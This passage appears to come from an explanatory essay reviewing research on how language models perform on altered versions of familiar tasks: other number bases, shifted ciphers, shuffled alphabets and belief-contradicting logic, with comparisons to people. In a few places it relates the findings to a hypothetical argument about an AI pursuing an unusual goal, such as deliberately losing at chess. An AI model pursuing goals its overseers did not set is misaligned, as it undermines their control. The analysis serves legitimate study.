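In some tasks, accuracy also depended on how far the altered condition was from the default. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 18.3% of the guitar chords right when the A string went up one note to B, 7.5% when it went up two notes to C, and 1.7% when the next string changed as well. The ukulele results followed this pattern less consistently.

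The researchers also used the logic task to test the effect of distance from the default without rewriting any problems. They asked each model whether the premises and conclusion were true in all 1,204 problems in the original collection, then fitted a statistical model to predict which problems each model would get right. The language models did better when they had rated more of the premises true, and worse when they had rated more of them false or uncertain. They also did better when the correct answer matched their rating of the conclusion, though none of these ratings should affect a system that only follows the logic.

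### Skills that partly carry over

Scores on the default and altered tasks tended to rise and fall together, so familiarity alone did not explain performance. When GPT-4 had to find one missing card in SET, it scored 100% under the usual rule and 61% under the altered one. When it had to find two cards, it scored 24% and 6%, and for all three cards, 15% and 3%. Chords that were difficult in the standard tuning were usually also difficult in the others. Models that were better at a default task were mostly better at its variants too.

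Wu and colleagues conclude from this correlation that ordinary tests are still useful, and that some of the reasoning transfers from the default task to the altered one. The correlation alone doesn't prove transfer, since a problem could be hard in both versions for separate reasons. But if a model had learned the two versions as unrelated tasks, there would be no particular reason to expect the correlation.

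The room task was the main exception. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 was the best of the four models on the default version, at 98%, and the worst when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees. PaLM-2 scored 84% on the default version and 91% on the rotated one. The companies may have trained the two models on text with different conventions. Wu and colleagues also mention a finding by Ian McKenzie and colleagues that larger models sometimes rely more on their training text when a task contradicts it. If that were generally true, more capable models would do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but in Wu and colleagues' study this was an exception.

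Longer sums generally widened the gap. These are GPT-4's scores in percent with the step-by-step prompt:

| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

When the numbers went from two digits to four, the gap for base 9 grew from about 60 points to 69, and the gap for base 16 grew from 24 points to 74. The researchers see this as a sign of memorisation. Longer sums should make little difference to a model that has stored the answers. If it has to work them out, it can make a mistake at each extra digit.

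The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorised most of their sums. It may instead have been more reliable at each step in base 10. Suppose a model gets each column right 96% of the time in base 10 and 62% of the time in base 9, with independent mistakes in each column. From two-digit to four-digit sums, its accuracy would fall from 92% to 85% in base 10 and from 38% to 15% in base 9, which is fairly close to what happened. The gap between the bases would grow even though the model worked out every sum in both. In bases 11 and 16, accuracy fell faster than this calculation predicts, so something else must have gone wrong there.

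### Worked examples and written steps

To see whether more help would close the gap, the researchers put up to 16 worked examples in the prompt before each two-digit sum. For 25 + 68 in base 11, the example explains that 5 + 8 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1, and that 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is 9, which gives 92. GPT-4's scores improved a great deal:

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
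|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank to between 11 and 13 points in the other bases. Wu and colleagues thought that more examples were unlikely to close the remaining gap because the improvement was levelling off. This is plausible for base 9, which gained less than 3 points from the last eight examples, but less clear for base 11, which gained more than 7. A single example made performance worse in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these are the two bases that use letters as digits.

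The examples removed about four-fifths of the base-9 gap without changing the model's weights. So GPT-4 could already do most of what base-9 addition requires, but often didn't when given only the instruction. This matters for the argument about unusual goals because it suggests that a large gap on the first attempt may be fairly easy to reduce.

Asking for a chain of thought had more mixed effects. It raised GPT-4's score on the altered SET game from 21% to 61%, and its score on melodies in unusual keys from 20.4% to 44.9%. But it lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%, and on the ukulele in standard tuning from 39.8% to 20.4%. It also lowered PaLM-2's accuracy on ordinary base-10 sums from 98.7% to 82.2%.

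The researchers suggest that asking a model to think step by step may make an easy task look harder than it is, so the model overcomplicates it. Alternatively, a model may have memorised the answers without learning how to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. In base 8, a single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%, which suggests that it mainly had trouble setting out its steps.

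A chain of thought can also narrow a gap by lowering accuracy on the familiar version. In the word-order task, GPT-4's average gap fell from about 22 points to 7, mostly because its accuracy on ordinary English dropped from 88% to 76%. Its average on the altered orders rose by only 3 points. In chess, the gap grew from 24 points to 34, because a chain of thought helped with the usual starting position but hardly at all with the altered one.

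These results only partly support the idea that a model's competence is limited to familiar tasks mainly when it answers immediately. But none of the four models was a reasoning model.

### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum in language models. The arithmetic task shows this. They chose sums whose answers differ from those in base 10, so a model that only recited base-10 answers would have scored zero in every other base. GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base 9, far below its base-10 score but also far above zero. Claude 1.3 scored 0.9%, which is much closer to pure recitation.

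Some accounts of the study put more emphasis on reciting. In July 2024, MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* reported that the models did no better than random guessing when the situation changed. That fairly describes the chess task, but the models scored above chance on most of the others. Hao Peng, a University of Illinois computer scientist who had given the researchers feedback on the study, told MIT News that models' ability to solve unseen tasks was perhaps far more limited than many people had expected.

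The researchers point out that their method could exaggerate the gap, because they had no objective way to make the two versions of a task equally hard. For example, a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in C major and then transpose it, which adds a step. They add that a model that needs this extra step may rely too heavily on the usual key, so the added difficulty is partly a symptom of the problem they wanted to measure.

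The altered SET game requires a step that the usual game doesn't. Suppose one of the two given cards shows two open green ovals and the other shows one solid green diamond. Under the usual rule, the third card must show three striped green squiggles, which we can work out without looking at the other cards. Under the altered rule, it could show either one or two striped green squiggles, so we also have to check which of those cards is on the table. This extra step probably doesn't account for the whole 39-point gap, but it makes the two versions harder to compare. This matters because, of the eleven tasks, this one is the most relevant to step 4 of the argument.

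The method could also understate the gap. Some of the altered conditions surely appear in the training text, which probably includes code for rotated drawings, so an entirely new condition might have caused a larger drop. Some variants also allow a shortcut, because a model that has memorised a logic problem about dogs can answer an altered version about headphones by replacing "headphones" with "dogs" and giving the remembered answer. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this, and they think it may explain why the models did fairly well on the logic problems with false premises.

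The researchers agree that the gap resembles the usual difference in machine learning between performance on training examples and on new ones. One could therefore call the result trivial, since a model should do better on the version it has seen most often. But they argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base, much as physicists can use mathematics to predict what would happen in a universe with different laws. They also expected that people could adapt to such changes given enough time, although they did not test any people.

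This seems a good answer. Some gap may have been obvious in advance, but it was not obvious that the gap would be 60 points for two-digit sums and 16 for logic, or that 16 examples would remove most of it. Also, only someone who already accepts that these models' skills depend on familiarity can raise the objection, and many people who saw GPT-4 pass difficult exams in 2023 drew a more generous conclusion.

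Wu and colleagues could not rule out that a better prompt would close the gap, but they thought it unlikely because the gap appeared across tasks with quite different prompts. They did not test the effects of further training. Reinforcement learning alone did not remove such drops in the small models tested in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). When the problems used rules that contradict known facts, the accuracy of a model with about seven billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

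## How the rarity of a task or an answer affects accuracy

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added more accurately in common number bases than in rare ones, but they didn't measure how often each base appears in text. The same year, McCoy and colleagues focused on frequency. They started from the fact that language models learn by predicting text, and worked out which tasks should be difficult for such models.

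They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common in text and when the correct answer is itself a probable piece of text, and that the probability of the input would matter less. Surprisingly, they expected these effects even for deterministic tasks, which have exactly one right answer. Reversing a list of words, for example, takes the same steps whether or not the result is a sensible sentence.

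### How a likely wrong answer can win

The argument uses Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations. For any possible answer to a prompt,

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(answer) × P(prompt | answer)

The left side is the probability of the answer given the prompt, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(answer), the prior, is how probable the answer is as a piece of text before we look at the prompt. P(prompt | answer), the fit, is how probable the prompt would be if that answer were right. In a deterministic task, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so the prior makes no difference. But a model has to learn the fit from examples, and if its estimates are slightly off, some wrong answers get a fit above zero and the prior starts to matter.

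One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. In this cipher, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned the cipher fairly well and considers only these two endings for the sentence:

| Ending | Prior | Fit to "bjy" | Prior × fit | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
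| owl (correct) | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 9% |
| own (wrong) | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 91% |

The letters fit "owl" 95 times better, but the prior probability of "own" is 999 times as high, so the wrong answer is more probable overall. GPT-4 did answer "own". A model that had learned the cipher better might give "own" a fit of 0.0001, and "owl" would then have a probability of about 90%. A model that had hardly learned the cipher would give both endings about the same fit, and the prior alone would determine the answer.

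This is also why rare tasks should be harder. A model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the fit poorly, so it will rely more on the prior. Rare inputs could cause the same problem, but neural networks usually handle new inputs to a familiar task well. The exception is a task with no method to learn, such as giving a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from a name. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages and for 23% of those mentioned least often.

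The formula describes the problem a model has to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model solves it by calculating a prior and a fit separately. In the journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues add that kinds of training other than next-word prediction probably have these effects too. Any system that learns from statistics would probably do worse on rare tasks, and any system that models text would probably favour high-probability text. So the experiments can support their account without showing that next-word prediction in particular causes these effects.

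### Common and rare versions of a task

There are 25 shift ciphers. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large sample of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt always stated the shift and gave one example.

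GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. GPT-4 got only 2% right with a shift of 2, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from counting through the alphabet, since a shift of 2 would then be harder than 1 and easier than 3.

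GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, since 13 appears mostly in forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy (%) | Rare version | Accuracy (%) |
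|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0 |
| Acronyms | Join the first letters | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |

The common linear function (the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion) and the rare one give different results for the same input, so the gap in accuracy might have come from the answers rather than the functions. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both functions had the same correct answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

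Both models also did better on the Celsius function when the prompt mentioned temperatures, perhaps because they had learned the function mainly as a fact about temperature. But adding a sentence that said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input also helped a good deal. Wording alone could change these scores, so small differences between them don't mean much.

Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order for numbers appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. So sorting backwards isn't generally harder for the model, and its large accuracy gap when sorting words probably comes from the rarity of reverse alphabetical order.

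### Probable and improbable answers

The researchers made three versions of each news sentence to vary the answer without changing the task. The probable version was the original, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable version, they shuffled the words of the second, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

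GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on which version was the correct answer:

| Task | Most probable answers (%) | Least probable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

In article swapping, the model has to turn "She distributed items the around room the" into "She distributed the items around the room". An improbable answer in this task almost always comes with an improbable input, so the 81-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the answer as well as the other two differences do. Further experiments suggested that the answer mattered more than the input.

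The errors are also what the Bayesian account predicts. When the researchers changed one word of a sentence to a similar but unlikely one, both models restored the likely word more often than they gave the unlikely word, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others" and "chanted" into "changed". With rare shifts, its answers were often famous lines unrelated to the coded message. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

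The shift of 13 also allows a comparison that holds the task fixed. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same letter, and encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 got 51% of the sentences right when it had to produce English but only 21% when it had to produce gibberish. The difficulty of the method can't explain this gap. Gibberish usually takes more pieces of text to write than English, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so the rarity of the output may not account for all of the 30-point difference.

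These tests mostly asked for an immediate answer, and the researchers claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't do them. In the 2024 version, McCoy and colleagues report that asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, but it still did better with common shifts and probable answers. Of the three other models they tested, Claude 3 Opus handled several rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to a general method, though it still did noticeably better with a shift of 13.

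### The follow-up on o1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so next-word prediction was no longer the only major influence on it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, leaving out the largest because the model was expensive to run.

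OpenAI's o1 was often much more accurate than earlier models, especially at article swapping, but its accuracy still rose with the probability of the answer in all four tasks that tested this. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

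The rarity of the task mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, but many of those scores were close to 100%, which could hide a difference. A difference did appear on harder versions of two tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. When the coded sentences were improbable, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

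A model can be about as accurate on an unfamiliar version of a task as on the familiar one and still use more tokens on it. o1 scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The same happened with common and rare ciphers, though not with the other three tasks.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways a reasoning model could still favour probable answers. The model writes its chain of thought by the same process as any other text, so the steps may also favour likely words. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and choose the one that ends in a plausible answer.

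### Partial repeats on later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full set of tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Studies that repeated parts of the cipher test suggest that the effect of task rarity can become very small.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on seven-letter words encoded with each of the 25 shifts, using 25 words per shift. GPT-4o got 79.5% right when simply asked to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% (615 of 625 words) at its highest effort setting. Even if all ten errors fell on the 22 less common shifts, its accuracy on those would be 98.2%, so rare shifts could have lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. But single words are easier than whole sentences, and these were all probable strings of letters, so the result doesn't show whether improbable answers still lowered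 accuracy.

They did in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, where Musawi and Lu (2025) compared real words with random nonsense. GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024, decoded these percentages correctly:

| Shift | Real words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 28 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | 68 | 32 |

The familiar shift of 3 was clearly the easiest for real words but gave no advantage for nonsense words, perhaps because GPT-4o partly remembered how common words look in Caesar's cipher. With only 25 texts in each group, the differences among the nonsense scores could easily be due to chance. When Musawi and Lu instead asked GPT-4o to write a program for the cipher, every program worked, whatever the shift and the text, so the model could write the general method as code even though it didn't reliably apply it when working on the text directly.

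A longer chain of thought doesn't guarantee that a model will give a correct but unusual answer, because its expectations about likely text can make it doubt the answer as it reasons. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often questioned a decoded text because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had similar doubts about the one example Musawi and Lu gave it, but kept going and got it right. These doubts are understandable, since a decoded message that comes out as gibberish usually means there was a mistake.

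Models can also follow instructions that go against the usual patterns of text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages with unusual rules to several models, including GPT-4o, without giving examples of correct output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that models only reproduce surface patterns, but they also found that the models still tended strongly toward plausible-sounding text. Both findings are consistent with the Bayesian account, in which a good enough fit can outweigh the prior.

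### Rare findings and counter-intuitive ones

An answer can also be improbable because it contradicts what most people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested this with 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists have estimated. In one well-known case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who came late, and lateness increased. These questions are counterfactual in the causal sense, because they are about what would have happened without the policy.

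The study labelled each finding obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. It then put the questions to GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with five kinds of prompt and ten repetitions, for 8,000 answers in all. It measured each finding's familiarity by the number of times other researchers had cited it.

The number of citations had no significant effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.08, p = 0.84). The models were about as accurate on counter-intuitive findings as on obvious ones, getting 69% and 68.2% right on questions with three options (increase, decrease or no significant change). But prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped less with counter-intuitive findings, raising accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 26.7 for obvious ones.

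Yanjie He concludes that the models know the findings but fail to reason with them when they conflict with intuition. The evidence on familiarity is too weak to support the claim that the models know the findings. The study included only prominent findings, so familiarity can't have varied much. The odds ratio and p-value also imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3. If the study used natural logarithms, as seems likely, 2.7 times as many citations could either halve or double the odds of a correct answer and still be consistent with the data.

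The evidence on intuition is somewhat better, but only eight of the three-option questions had counter-intuitive answers. The models did very badly on two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and the effect of US right-to-carry gun laws on violent crime (38%), but averaged about 79% on the other six, better than on the obvious findings. The wording may also have caused some errors. If a model reproduces the finding that the fines increased lateness but doesn't account for the question being about a world without fines, it will wrongly answer "increase". Step-by-step reasoning could help by keeping track of that reversal, whether or not the finding is intuitive.

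The cipher tests keep the method the same and change the shift or the sentence, so they separate rarity from difficulty quite well. They can't separate rarity from counter-intuitiveness, because an improbable sentence is both uncommon and unexpected. The policy cases could in principle, since a famous finding can be counter-intuitive, but they don't control for difficulty and include no obscure findings. A better test would include famous and obscure examples of both intuitive and counter-intuitive findings, with questions that take the same number of steps.

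The results are compatible. In Bayesian terms, a counter-intuitive finding has a low prior. Many people have written about the daycare study, but far more have written as if fines discourage bad behaviour, so a model could have learned the study well and still tend to give the usual answer.

This suggests that a model with an unusual goal might struggle less with the goal's rarity than with steps that look wrong. Running a paperclip factory involves fewer such steps than losing at chess on purpose, where the best move may be to give away the queen.

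## Whether people show the same drop

People also learn most of their skills on the familiar versions of tasks. Almost everyone has practised adding in base 10, but very few have added in base 9. If people's accuracy fell as much as a model's when the task changed, the default-counterfactual gap wouldn't be a sign of a defect peculiar to language models. It could still be a real weakness, but one that comes with learning from experience.

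Testing people also helps check the assumption in step 1 of the argument that the two versions of a task are about equally hard. If people do as well on the altered version, despite their lifelong habit of doing the ordinary one, then it can't be much harder, and something else must explain a model's drop. If people do worse too, we learn less, because either difficulty or habit could be the cause. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), used people this way when they gave GPT-3 puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. They treated the human scores as a check that the puzzles were sound, not as evidence about GPT-3's ability to reason.

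### Logic problems that agree or clash with belief

Psychologists have known for decades that people reason better when the correct answer fits what they already believe, a pattern they call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested language models for the same effect, and the researchers added data from 985 people in 2023. The five models in the comparison, including GPT-3.5 and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, are now very old. The researchers kept the logical form of each problem and changed what it was about. This mostly changes the wording, but the new wording also evokes different beliefs.

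The easiest of their three tasks was natural language inference, which here meant completing a comparison. For example, if seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas. In the altered version, the premise is that seas are smaller than puddles, so the right answer is that puddles are bigger than seas. People and models were both highly accurate on both versions, and the researchers found no statistically significant content effect in either group.

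The effect was clear for syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, the argument "all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays" sounds fine but is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", the form stays the same but people are much less likely to accept the argument. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. People and models both erred mainly by calling an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

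The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

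Lampinen and colleagues wrote new realistic and arbitrary rules. One realistic rule required skydivers to have a parachute, and one arbitrary rule required cards with a plural word to have a positive emotion. In their first group of participants, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.9 times as high for realistic rules, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to nearly eight times. This corresponds to about 15% correct for a typical realistic rule and 6% for a typical arbitrary one. Picking two cards at random would give 17%. The difference is only 9 points because people did badly on both versions. If they had scored 85% on realistic rules, the same change in odds would have meant about 66% on arbitrary ones.

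All five models also did better on realistic rules, although the evidence was marginal for two of them. The models generally got more right than people did, and their content effects were generally larger. When the researchers reversed the realistic rules, for example by saying that skydivers needed a wetsuit, the models mostly fell to about chance, and people also did poorly.

The 16-point drop that Wu and colleagues found when GPT-4 reasoned from false premises has a close human parallel. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned people's mistakes from the text people wrote. Alternatively, both could have learned to rely on belief because it usually helps, since most situations people meet, and most sentences a model has to predict, are believable. Either way, we can't infer from a content effect alone that a system is incapable of logic unless we infer the same about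 people.

### Puzzles with a new alphabet

In a dispute over letter-string analogies, people's performance dropped much less than models' when the puzzles were altered. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple way to study how people see analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 did better on such puzzles than 57 undergraduates.

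Critics changed the alphabet to see whether GPT-3 was relying on familiar sequences of letters. Hodel and West shuffled all 26 letters into an order that begins "x y l k w".

Suppose "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", and we have to change "p d i c" in the same way. In the new alphabet, n comes right after t, so the last letter has again moved one place along. The letter after c is s, so the answer is "p d i s". Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer "p d i d".

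In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks. Later that year, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they added harder puzzles, some with a complication such as a target string in reverse order or with every letter doubled. The table gives the percentage correct over all alphabets, including the ordinary one.

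| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| 1 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that GPT models get about 60% right with the ordinary alphabet. About a fifth of the simplest puzzles used that alphabet, so the models' average on the altered ones must have been roughly 39%, about 20 points lower.

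The contrast between people and models was weaker on harder puzzles, as people coped with the new alphabet mainly when the rest of the puzzle was easy. With one complication, people's accuracy also fell substantially when symbols replaced letters. People and models both did badly on puzzles with three complications, regardless of the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell also gave both groups grids of digits with one digit missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the missing digit is 6. In one variant the blank could be anywhere in the grid, and in another, symbols replaced the digits.

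| | Ordinary grid (%) | Blank moved (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the ordinary grids, but its score fell 33 points when the blank was moved, while people's scores didn't fall. A likely reason is that the missing digit comes last in the ordinary grid, so a model can find it by continuing the text. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either GPT-4 or people. How much a change matters evidently depends on how the solver works, so we can't safely judge it by how small the change looks to us.

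### The reply about counting

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) attributes the shuffled-alphabet failures to counting. It argues that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models of that period were bad at counting through lists. In the example above, "b f z t" is 6, 7, 8, 9 and "b f z n" is 6, 7, 8, 10. Since "p d i c" is 21, 22, 23, 24, the answer is 21, 22, 23, 25, or "p d i s". A model could understand the analogy and still fail because it got the positions wrong.

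The researchers tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. Some of their puzzles moved a letter one place along, and others moved it two. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right, and asking for a chain of thought helped somewhat but left it well below people. With code, it did about as well as people, usually converting letters into positions without being told to. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

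In the 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues strengthened the result by testing the system with code on a second shuffled alphabet, which they had just made up. It did equally well, but the preprint's error counts imply that it solved only 70 of 120 puzzles (58%). It failed nine of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence with a letter two places along, because it assumed the distance was one instead of using code to check. It also failed all 20 puzzles that required correcting one wrong letter in a sequence, though in 16 of them it followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

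Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles don't require counting. To solve the example, you only need to know that s comes after c, not that c is the 24th letter. Their comprehension checks support this, since GPT-4 correctly named the next letter in an altered alphabet every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Webb and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 correctly gave the distance between two letters of their alphabet only 10.8% of the time. These findings are compatible, since a model may give the next letter when asked for it and still fail to identify two given letters as neighbours. But trouble with counting seems a better explanation for the puzzles with two-place moves than for those with one-place moves, and it doesn't explain why moving the blank in a grid of digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy so much.

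The exchange showed that GPT-4's low scores on shuffled alphabets weren't evidence of a general inability to reason by analogy, since it reached the human level once it could use code for one subtask. But it didn't settle whether the network itself had a general skill. The code turned an unfamiliar alphabet into familiar numbers. Lewis and Mitchell can fairly object that this avoids what the puzzle was meant to test, and Webb and colleagues can fairly reply that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones.

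The model without tools is the right thing to study for a theory of what next-word prediction teaches a network. The score with code is a better guide to how well an AI agent would pursue an unusual goal, because the agent would normally have a computer.

### Competence, performance and a fair comparison

Wu and colleagues expected that people could adapt given enough time, and they explained this using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a speaker knows about their language, and performance is what they produce, including slips caused by tiredness or limited memory. On this view, someone who gets a base-9 sum wrong under time pressure is competent at addition in any base and only needs more time to show it.

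It's plausible that people could adapt to base 9 given enough time, but the Wason results suggest that time alone isn't always enough. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but were still close to chance on arbitrary ones. They chose to take longer, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways. A bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer didn't clearly help either, and in an earlier study even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right.

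If we excuse people's errors as lapses of performance, we can't treat every error by a model as proof that it lacks competence. For instance, the worked examples that removed most of GPT-4's base-9 gap seem to have brought out a competence that the first test missed. But one can explain away any failure like this, so a claim of hidden competence should predict what kind of help would reveal it, as Webb and colleagues did with code.

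Andrew Lampinen, who led the work on content effects, has cautioned that people in these comparisons often get instructions and practice that models do not. Wu and colleagues cite his work and concede that their own test may not have given models enough of a chance, but they add that a sizeable gap remained after the worked examples. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the instructions from their own test, Chinchilla's content effect on the simple comparisons became much stronger.

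Giving people and models the same help can still be unfair. Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved a practice puzzle and then saw its solution. When the researchers gave the GPT models a similar prompt with a solved example, the models did worse than with a shorter prompt that had none. Lampinen and colleagues note that examples of wrong answers can help people learn but tend to make models worse, presumably because a model infers that it should sometimes answer wrongly. Practice can also increase a model's content effect, as when five solved examples made Chinchilla better at realistic Wason rules but hardly better at arbitrary ones.

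The comparison also depends on which people take part. Lewis and Mitchell screened their online participants for a perfect approval record. On the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, these participants did better than the undergraduates in the original study. GPT-3 beat the undergraduates but not the online participants.

More recently, *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave people the same grading rubric and sample gradings as reasoning models, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people instructions that matched the models' prompts. Neither study altered a familiar task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, also has human baselines.

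### One-word changes and recent models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, come closer to giving people and recent reasoning models the same altered tasks. They asked 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers, and often changed only a single word to make the altered version. In one problem, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In the altered version, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder, but both people and models often got this wrong.

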